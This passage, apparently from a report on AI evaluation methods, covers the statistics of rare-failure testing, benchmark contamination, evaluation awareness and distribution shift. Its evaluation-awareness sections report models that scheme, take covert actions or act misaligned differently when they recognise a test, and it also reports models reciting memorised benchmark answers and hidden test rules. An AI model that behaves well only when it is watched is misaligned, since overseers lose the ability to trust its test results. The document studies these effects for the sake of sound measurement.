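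Safety testers can argue that a representative test is unsuitable for detecting rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Attackers also send atypical requests and keep trying until something works, so a model's average behaviour in past traffic is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

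This is a good reason to use targeted tests, with cases chosen because they are likely to cause a failure. For a claim about skilled attackers, attacks by skilled people are the representative cases. But the failure rate on such a test does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only 0.038% of its replies to ChatGPT users.

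If a model does not fail on any of n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The limit applies only to the mix of cases from which the prompts came, and it is too low if many of the prompts are variations on one another.

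Expert attackers can learn more from far fewer attempts if their methods distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack campaign finds a failure in a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

A campaign finds something with probability q₁ in a dangerous model and q₀ in an acceptable one. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing reduces the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is 0.85, the odds fall only to two thirds, because the campaign nearly always finds something in acceptable models too. Testers can estimate q₁ by trying the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, developers often have such models but almost never report the result.

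| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| About 1 reply in 1,000 has this fault | A large random sample from use |
| Fewer than 1 reply in 1,000 has it | About 3,000 random cases from use without a failure |
| People can make the system do this | One confirmed failure, however unusual the prompt |
| Skilled attackers will probably not manage it | Several failed campaigns, using methods that work on a model known to be dangerous |
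| Nobody can make the system do this | Neither kind of test |

Evaluators can sometimes combine the two approaches by testing many dangerous cases and then reweighting the results to match how often such cases occur in use. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is about toxic chemicals. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about ten of them. If evaluators instead search the records for 5,000 such conversations, and the model gives an unsafe reply in 50, its failure rate on the topic is 1%. Multiplying that rate by the topic's share of conversations, 1/10,000, gives one unsafe reply per million conversations overall. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method.

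Evaluators can also give extra weight to cases where a failure would do the most harm. Qi and colleagues point out that the result is then an assessment of risk rather than an estimate of average performance in use. Both calculations require knowing how common each kind of case is. Evaluators can test requests that no user has made yet by writing the cases themselves, but they can only guess how often people will make such requests.

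## Test items that a system has seen or recognises as tests

A test case with a correct label and a well-chosen topic can still be a poor guide to how a system will perform on new cases if the system saw it during training or recognises it as a test.

### How memorised items change a score

Most contamination happens because test items and training data both come from the public internet. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from popular open-source projects, and many developers train models on those projects' code and release notes. People also post benchmarks online with the answers.

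Suppose a system has memorised a share m of the test items and can solve a share a of new ones. If it gets every memorised item right, its score is

s = m + (1 − m)a.

A system that has memorised 20% of the test items and solves 60% of new ones scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, which is 8 points too high. In general, memorising a fraction m of the items adds m(1 − a) to the score of a system that solves a fraction a of new ones, so the same contamination helps weak systems most. A system that solves 90% of new items would gain only 2 points from memorising 20% of the test. A system that has memorised none of the items and solves 65% of new ones would rank below the first system, although it solves more new items.

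Evaluators who know which items a system has memorised can leave them out, and the score returns to 60% if the remaining items are equally hard. In practice, they have to infer which items those are from the system's behaviour.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found flawed tests, also looked for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, original fix and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the task beyond what was in the prompt. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or details of the description word for word.

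The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix. Gemini received only a task's identifier and gave the exact change to a line of Django, a web framework. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the program should not query the database when the username is missing. Its fix also checked for a missing password, a check that is in the original fix but not in the hint. Claude quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from older versions of the library without seeing the fix.

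OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had experts reveal each task's description piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. For every model they examined, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled part of the fix or its tests. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which is weaker evidence. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study found that models could name file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

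The best evidence that memory raises scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory would add about 6 points to the score if it explained all of them. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, but memory may also have helped with tasks that were not flawed.

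### Comparing old tasks with new versions

Evaluators can estimate how much having seen the test items affects a system's scores by writing new items that closely resemble the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and some models scored lower on the new set, GSM1k. Researchers now make similar comparisons with programming tasks.

Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing the bugs. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the fix. For example, they could rename Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`.

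| Model | Original tasks | Description reworded | Names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the description had little effect, so paraphrasing the questions is not enough to rule out contamination. The models also took more actions on the disguised tasks. DeepSeek took about 100 per task instead of 46, and used most of the extra actions to navigate the code.

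Changing the names stops a model from using legitimate knowledge as well as memorised answers. A programmer who knows Django well would also be slower if somebody renamed all its parts. Renaming may therefore make the test too hard to support a claim about fixing new bugs in Django. It better suits claims about a company's private code, which no model has seen.

To check that the disguise did not make tasks harder, the researchers applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is reassuring but weak evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise, and a quarter of 19 is only about five tasks, a drop small enough that chance variation could offset it.

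*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares models' scores on 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE with their scores on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of those tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Epoch AI, a research group, describes DeepSWE's tasks as written from scratch and never added to the projects they concern, so the models could not have found the fixes in those projects' histories. The models may have trained on the published tasks or on close imitations of them, or the changed tasks may be harder, and the drop in scores is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

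Qin and colleagues found more specific evidence in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test for agents. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. Asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in 1 of 63. A model might know the usual vocal ranges from textbooks. In an earlier study, however, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which makes textbook knowledge a less likely explanation for the hidden rules in general.

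### What each detection method misses

| Method | What it misses | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to recite items | Items it has learned but does not recite exactly | Items it can work out from related ones |
| Comparing items from before and after training | New items that repeat old ones | A newer set that is harder |
| Comparing items with fresh equivalents | Memorised items it could have solved anyway | Equivalents that are harder than the originals |
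| Looking for agreement with known wrong labels | Memorised items with correct labels | Lucky guesses and shared misconceptions |

The clearest evidence that a model has seen a test is its ability to recite the items. Qin and colleagues tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test, in order and with the recorded answers, and in one question it reproduced the misspelling "examble". It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

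The researchers counted an item as recited only if the question, any options and the recorded answer all matched. This rule misses many items that a model has seen. ERNIE recited only 6% of HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems but has more tests and its own stored solutions. The rule can also flag models that haven't seen the items. All four models appeared to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can write the other.

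Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, counting every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. These scores are lower bounds on ability. The same rule would give 48% to the system in the earlier example, which solves 60% of new items.

ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2% when questions it had recited no longer earned credit, but only 19.9% of the questions were then still eligible. It therefore solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, compared with 92% of those it had recited. Either most of its ability at school mathematics is real, or it had also memorised many questions that it did not recite. Its drop to last place shows how much of the tests had leaked into its training, but does not show that it is the weakest model.

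Comparisons between older and newer tasks can be even harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of the newer tasks. That gap of almost 30 points is larger than the 11 points it lost when the tasks were disguised, so much of the gap probably arises because the newer tasks are harder.

Agreement with wrong labels is useful because evaluators can check it without access to a model's training data or internal workings. However, they have to audit the labels first, and agreement does not prove that a system saw the test. EVA-02, for example, could have learned to repeat ImageNet's errors from the training photographs.

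Other checks look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asks a model for the exact wording of a missing wrong option, which the model usually cannot work out from the question. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares agents' successful solutions with the original fixes and finds them too different to be word-for-word copies. A model could still have remembered one useful detail, such as a parameter name, and written the rest itself.

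### The cost of keeping tests unseen

A private test gives developers nothing to train on, but outsiders cannot check its labels. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public. Private tests are also expensive. OpenAI recommends tests like its own GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but calls the approach "resource-intensive". The questions may not stay private either, because evaluators usually have to send them to a developer's servers to run the model.

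Dated tests add new items regularly and score each model only on items that appeared after its training. They can remain public, but they are often small. With 110 tasks, a score of 17% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Scores may also change from one month to the next because the tasks differ, so evaluators have to run old and new models on the same month's items to compare them fairly.

Regenerated tests, such as the disguised projects, can give each run a different version of the same task. This preserves the original collection, but someone has to check that every version is still correct and equally difficult. Chen and colleagues ran the projects' tests on the rewritten code to check that the bug remained and nothing else had broken. Regenerated tests can also take more computation. DeepSeek processed about three and a half times as much text on the disguised tasks.

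The easiest remedy is to remove suspicious items. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. But if developers remove different problems, their scores no longer come from the same test. For most benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is to publish a sample that outsiders can audit, keep a larger set private, and run every system on both, which makes it easy to spot a system that does unusually well on the public sample.

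None of these measures helps if a system can look up the answers during the test, so evaluators have to control what it can access.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can affect test results even if every item is new. Evaluators mainly measure it by searching the model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested, asking the model to tell tests from real use, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

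The UK AI Security Institute used the first two methods in a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

The researchers also tested what made the tests recognisable. They took ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's use of Claude and ran them in the simulated environment built for the sabotage tests. Models were then given pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the simulated one. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The models recognised the sabotage tests more easily, so the main clue was probably the task rather than the simulation.

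A more realistic simulation would not remove that clue. But if a company really gave a model such an unusual task, the model might suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test could still be a good guide to its behaviour on the real task.

Models can also show signs of recognising a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs that it was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for such signs as about 26% on SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in real conversations used with the users' consent.

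*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being tested in six open models. It used probes, simple formulas that detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The prompts that scored as most test-like on the probe were barely more likely to produce a remark about testing, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

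Probes may partly detect the format of benchmark questions. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that they mostly respond to a benchmark-like structure and fail on free-form prompts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar problem in 37 open models asked to identify tests. The best score was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts and 0.622 when some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat.

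### Whether recognition changes behaviour

For measurement, the important quantity is the difference that recognition makes to behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues define it as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in settings like real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer considers up to 10% in use acceptable. If ED is −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model fails a standard that it seemed to meet.

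They also prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal ED. A model that behaves well in every test and never in use averages 50%, and so does one that behaves well half the time in both. An ordinary benchmark has only test-like settings, so it estimates P_T and gives no direct information about P_D.

Several experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they added reasoning about being evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes a test that directly altered the model's internal activity. Weakening one pattern linked to test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour,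 while random changes had much smaller effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

However, changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its awareness of being tested. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons linked to a model's remarks about being tested. Suppressing these neurons almost eliminated the remarks and made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests. But the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, and when the researchers preserved that contribution, many refusals returned while the remarks stayed rare. Some of the effect in the Claude experiments could have a similar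 cause, so the size of that effect is not a reliable estimate of ED.

Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the reply, and fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real. When the researchers shifted the internal activity of one Llama model towards "evaluation", harmful requests succeeded more often, which is the opposite of what the Claude experiments suggest.

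One reason may be that models recognise different kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning about risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the request as a test of its limits. A single awareness rate combines both kinds of case, so we cannot tell from it whether the test overstates or understates safety.

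Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of awareness and its effects across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant. Models that were better at identifying tests were less affected by how a harmful request was presented. A model's skill at identifying tests did not correlate significantly with how clearly a probe could detect the difference inside it. Evaluators therefore cannot estimate ED from a model's skill at identifying tests.

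### Testing the same task in two settings

A model may still behave differently in tests after evaluators remove every test in which it mentions being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of note in Python code, more often in test-like settings. After they removed all detected remarks about testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained these models to behave differently, the results show that a gap can survive without any remarks, but not how common such gaps are.

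A more direct method is to compare results on the same task in a test-like setting and a realistic one. Replayed conversations can supply the realistic setting. The grader has to apply the same standard to both, or a difference in grading could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour. Nayan and colleagues checked for this kind of error by running identical harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average.

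If evaluators cannot make the comparison, they can still calculate how much recognition could affect the result. Suppose a model recognises 16% of the cases in a test and misbehaves in none of the test's cases. If its behaviour in the recognised cases is no guide to its behaviour in use, its rate of misbehaviour on the same tasks in use could be anywhere from 0% to 16%, before allowing for sampling error. The upper limit would be higher if the model also recognised some cases without the evaluators noticing.

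## Changes in the world after the labels were collected

In the invented figures for the bank, the fraud filter classifies 86% of messages correctly when the bank starts using it and 81% a year later. The filter has not changed, so the drop must come from a change in the messages or in their true labels. The remedy depends on which changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the input, such as the text of a message, and y its true label. Then p(x) describes how common each input is, p(y) how common each label is, p(y | x) how likely a label is for a given input, and p(x | y) which inputs occur with a given label. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

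- Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) The bank takes on many corporate customers, so invoices become more common, but an invoice with a given wording is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
- Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x | y). Fraud doubles, but fraudulent messages still look like the old fraudulent ones, and honest messages like the old honest ones.
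- Concept shift changes p(y | x) and, in its pure form, leaves p(x) alone. A parcel company stops asking for delivery fees by message, and thieves start to send the same requests. The bank receives the same messages as before, but they are now fraudulent.

Under covariate shift, the old labels remain correct, and the filter is as likely as before to misclassify any given message. Evaluators can therefore reweight the old results to match the new mix of messages, unless that mix includes kinds of message the test lacked. Under concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong for the new period, and reweighting cannot correct them.

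Jacovi and colleagues assume that distribution shift barely affects the "underlying mechanism", a term they do not define. Since their first assumption covers both the mix of cases and the labels, the mechanism seems to include both p(x) and p(y | x), in which case all three kinds of shift alter it. This broader reading suits their purpose better than one in which "mechanism" means only how answers depend on inputs, because covariate shift would then leave the mechanism intact even though the bank's score could be badly wrong. Whether a shift is small enough to ignore depends on the claim.

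### A detector that meets fewer positive cases

Label shift can ruin one claim about a system and leave another untouched. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it catches 90% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones. If a share π of cases is positive, the share of its alarms that are correct is

0.9π / [0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)].

In a test with 500 positive and 500 negative cases, a detector raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. Suppose only one case in twenty is positive when the detector is in use. With the same error rates, among 1,000 cases it detects 45 of the 50 positives and raises 95 false alarms on the 950 negatives. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32%, are correct.

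The system's accuracy is 90% both times. A bank that tracked only accuracy would not notice any change, but the staff who check the alarms would find that two out of three are false.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

When accuracy does fall, evaluators with labelled cases from both periods can estimate how much each kind of change contributed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the difficulty that they can compare p(y | x) between two periods only for inputs that occur in both. They therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

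s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p(x) is the old mix of inputs and q(x) the new one. Let R_old(x) and R_new(x) be the system's error rate on input x in each period. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

1. the average of R_old over the shared inputs, minus its average over the old inputs;
2. the average of R_new − R_old over the shared inputs;
3. the average of R_new over the new inputs, minus its average over the shared inputs.

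Suppose half the bank's old messages were texts and half were emails. The filter was wrong on 10% of the texts and 18% of the emails, or 14% overall. A year later, half the messages are emails and half come from a new app. The filter is wrong on 20% of the emails and 18% of the app messages, or 19% overall. Only emails occur in both periods, so the shared distribution consists entirely of emails.

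| Comparison | Error rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All old messages → emails, old period | 14% → 18% | +4 |
| Emails, old period → emails, new period | 18% → 20% | +2 |
| Emails, new period → all new messages | 20% → 19% | −1 |

The bank's score fell 4 points because the easy texts disappeared and 2 points because emails themselves changed, but it regained 1 point because the app messages are slightly easier than emails.

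Real inputs rarely fall into such neat groups, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They weight each old input by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new input by the estimated probability that it is old. The inputs that are hardest to classify as old or new therefore count most.

The main example compares two places, but the same arithmetic applies to two periods. A model trained in West Virginia to predict from census data whether people had jobs was right about 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. The drop was 8.4 points before rounding. Of that, 6.3 points, give or take about 2, came from a difference in how the inputs related to employment. The two changes in the mix of people contributed 0.8 and 1.4 points.

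The researchers had created this shift by leaving education out of the model's inputs. Marylanders tend to be better educated than West Virginians, so two people with the same recorded age and family could have different chances of a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, it reached 70% in Maryland. Apparent concept shift may therefore be a change in something that nobody recorded, and adding an input may fix it at a lower cost than collecting thousands of new labels.

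In another experiment, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to everyone. Accuracy fell by 17 points, and nearly all of the drop came from inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The researchers acknowledge that the method's division between the two changes in the mix is partly arbitrary. The calculation also fails if the periods have no inputs in common, and the method explains only the average drop.

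### Finding the groups that lose most

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding drops in a model's performance within groups that an average hides. The user first sets the smallest group size and the smallest drop worth detecting. A statistical test then checks whether any group of at least that size has had a larger drop, either because its mix of inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes did. If so, further tests check which few variables could account for the drop.

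The researchers applied SHIFT to an academic hospital's model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% at a second hospital that serves poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of that hospital's patients. The tests pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. Retraining might have hidden this fault without removing it. After the researchers corrected it, the tests no longer found a significant loss from the change in inputs.

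A negative result from SHIFT is weaker evidence. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each source and a real change in outcomes for one group, the test detected the change in only 56% of trials. Two older tests detected it in 26% and 6% of trials.

### Nine years in intensive care

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, measured how models' performance decayed at a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator and sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). They then tested the models on patients from later years, up to 2017–2019.

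The loss was largest for sepsis, where the AUROC fell by 0.090. The AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also calculated what the change would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Missed, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without |
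|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The old model therefore produced one more miss and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Label shift alone could not have caused this, because it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, and here sensitivity fell from 65% to 57% and specificity from 72% to 64%. The evidence is stronger for the extra false alarms than for the extra miss, because each test period had only about 100 patients with sepsis, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the extra miss.

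Retraining on data up to 2016 recovered part of the lost performance, though some of the gain may be due to the larger training set. Guo and colleagues also tried several methods that aim to make models robust by learning patterns that stay the same across periods, but none did clearly better than ordinary retraining.

In Cai and colleagues' study of satellite images, training a model to form similar internal representations of old and new images did not make it better than a standard model at classifying the new ones. The training cut the loss from changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from a changed relation between representations and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points.

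### Estimating accuracy without new labels

All these comparisons need labels from the new period, which are often expensive or slow to arrive. New inputs are usually free, but accuracy can't be estimated from them alone without further assumptions, as *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) explains. If the inputs have exactly the same distribution as before, any method that looks only at inputs must give the same estimate whether the labels have stayed the same or all reversed. Concept shift of any size can therefore go undetected in unlabelled data.

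If evaluators assume covariate shift, they can reweight old labelled cases to match the new inputs. If they assume label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and they can work out the new share of positives from the alarm rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For the detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, an alarm rate of 14% gives

(0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 5%.

But a fall in sensitivity could produce the same alarm rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two situations. If 10% of cases are positive and sensitivity has fallen to 50%, the detector raises 50 correct alarms and 90 false ones per 1,000 cases, which is also 14%. It now misses half the positives instead of a tenth.

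Chen and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift. It allows the labels and a few input variables to change together, as long as the other variables keep the same distribution for each combination of the label and those few. For example, the share of customers who leave a company may rise in some states and fall in others, while the customers who leave in each state look much like those who left before. Their algorithm searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few variables and that make the old data match the new inputs. This can identify the new accuracy only if the unchanged variables differ enough between the classes. On real data sets, the algorithm's estimates had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods.

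That makes it useful as an early warning. But a good match to the new inputs does not prove that the assumption holds, so confirming the estimate requires labels.

### Shifts that the system causes

A system can also change the relation it was trained to predict, because people act on its output. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show that this can happen even when the population stays exactly the same. Let π be the share of people with a given set of characteristics who receive some intervention, μ₁ their chance of the outcome with it, and μ₀ their chance without it. Then

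p(y = 1 | x) = (1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁.

If a prediction changes who receives the intervention, π changes, and so does p(y | x).

In one invented example, the outcome is becoming a homeowner and the intervention is a loan. Applicants with low incomes have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one. If lenders approve 30% of them, 45% become homeowners, and a model that predicts "no" for all of them is right 55% of the time. Suppose lenders then use the model to find people who need help and raise the approval rate to 90%. Now 76% become homeowners, and the same prediction is right only 24% of the time. If lenders raise the rate for only one sex, a model that was equally reliable for men and women becomes more reliable for one than the other.

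When people act on a correct warning and prevent a failure, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a system flags 100 machines, 40 of which would break down without servicing. The factory services all 100 and prevents 30 of the breakdowns, so the records show 10 correct alarms instead of 40. If engineers retrain the system on those records, it will learn that such machines are fairly safe.

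Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging predictions by the counterfactual outcome, or what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody observes this for a machine that was serviced. To estimate it, evaluators need either records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, or a random sample of flagged cases that received no intervention. A factory might leave some cheap pumps unserviced for this purpose, but a hospital could hardly leave patients in danger untreated.

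### Answer keys that expire

For general-purpose models, the clearest form of concept shift is a question whose answer has changed. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took questions whose answers can change over time from five popular sets of factual questions, and compared the stored answers with ones that a model retrieved from the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. On 24% of these questions in one set, Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong.

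These are shares of the time-sensitive questions only, and the shares for the whole sets are lower. When people checked a sample of the retrieved answers, about a tenth were wrong, which probably inflates the figures. The highest figure, for BoolQ, is the most doubtful because each question comes with a passage, and if the task is to answer from that passage, the old answer is still right.

Putting a date in the question keeps the label correct when the world changes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) ties each label in a Japanese benchmark to the date of its evidence. But such a test measures knowledge of what was true on that date, which becomes less useful to users over time.

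Correct answers that depend on live web pages can become wrong within weeks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as choosing products or planning trips, and checks each claim against the current version of the page that the agent cites. The average score for one fixed set of outputs fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, because prices and other details on the pages had changed. New runs by three agents a month apart showed no systematic decline. An evaluator who collected two agents' outputs in May, but graded one set in May and the other in June, could mistake this 7.6-point drop for a difference in ability.

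### Test environments that break

Agents also depend on software that other people keep changing. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Its makers checked it extensively before release, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 tasks within months. Changes in software packages, public interfaces or web content after release had affected 12 of the 28.

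The researchers repaired the tasks and ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places in the ranking, but the overall order stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958). Most of the gain came from five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions, so changes after release probably explain the smaller part.

Such breakages are easier to find than most label errors because evaluators can rerun the reference solution. If it used to pass and now fails, something other than the agent has changed. In the audit, this check caught every task that had broken after release, while inexpensive AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks those were. The check would miss a change that blocks other valid solutions but not the reference one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a breakage in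 SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for a Django task now fail even with the original fix.

Evaluators can avoid breakages by freezing the environment. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) records the replies of live services and plays them back, so every agent gets the same data. However, an agent that makes a request unlike any in the recording gets an error, so an original and correct approach can fail. A frozen test is better for comparing agents, while a live test is better for learning whether an agent works today.

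Evaluators who repair a live test need to publish each version. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), nobody maintained the web benchmark WebVoyager, so companies adjusted it themselves. One dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were hard but possible. Another changed a task that asked for a five-star biscuit recipe so that it accepted any with at least 4.5 stars. As a result, the scores these companies report under the benchmark's name come from different versions of the test.

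### How many fresh labels, and how often

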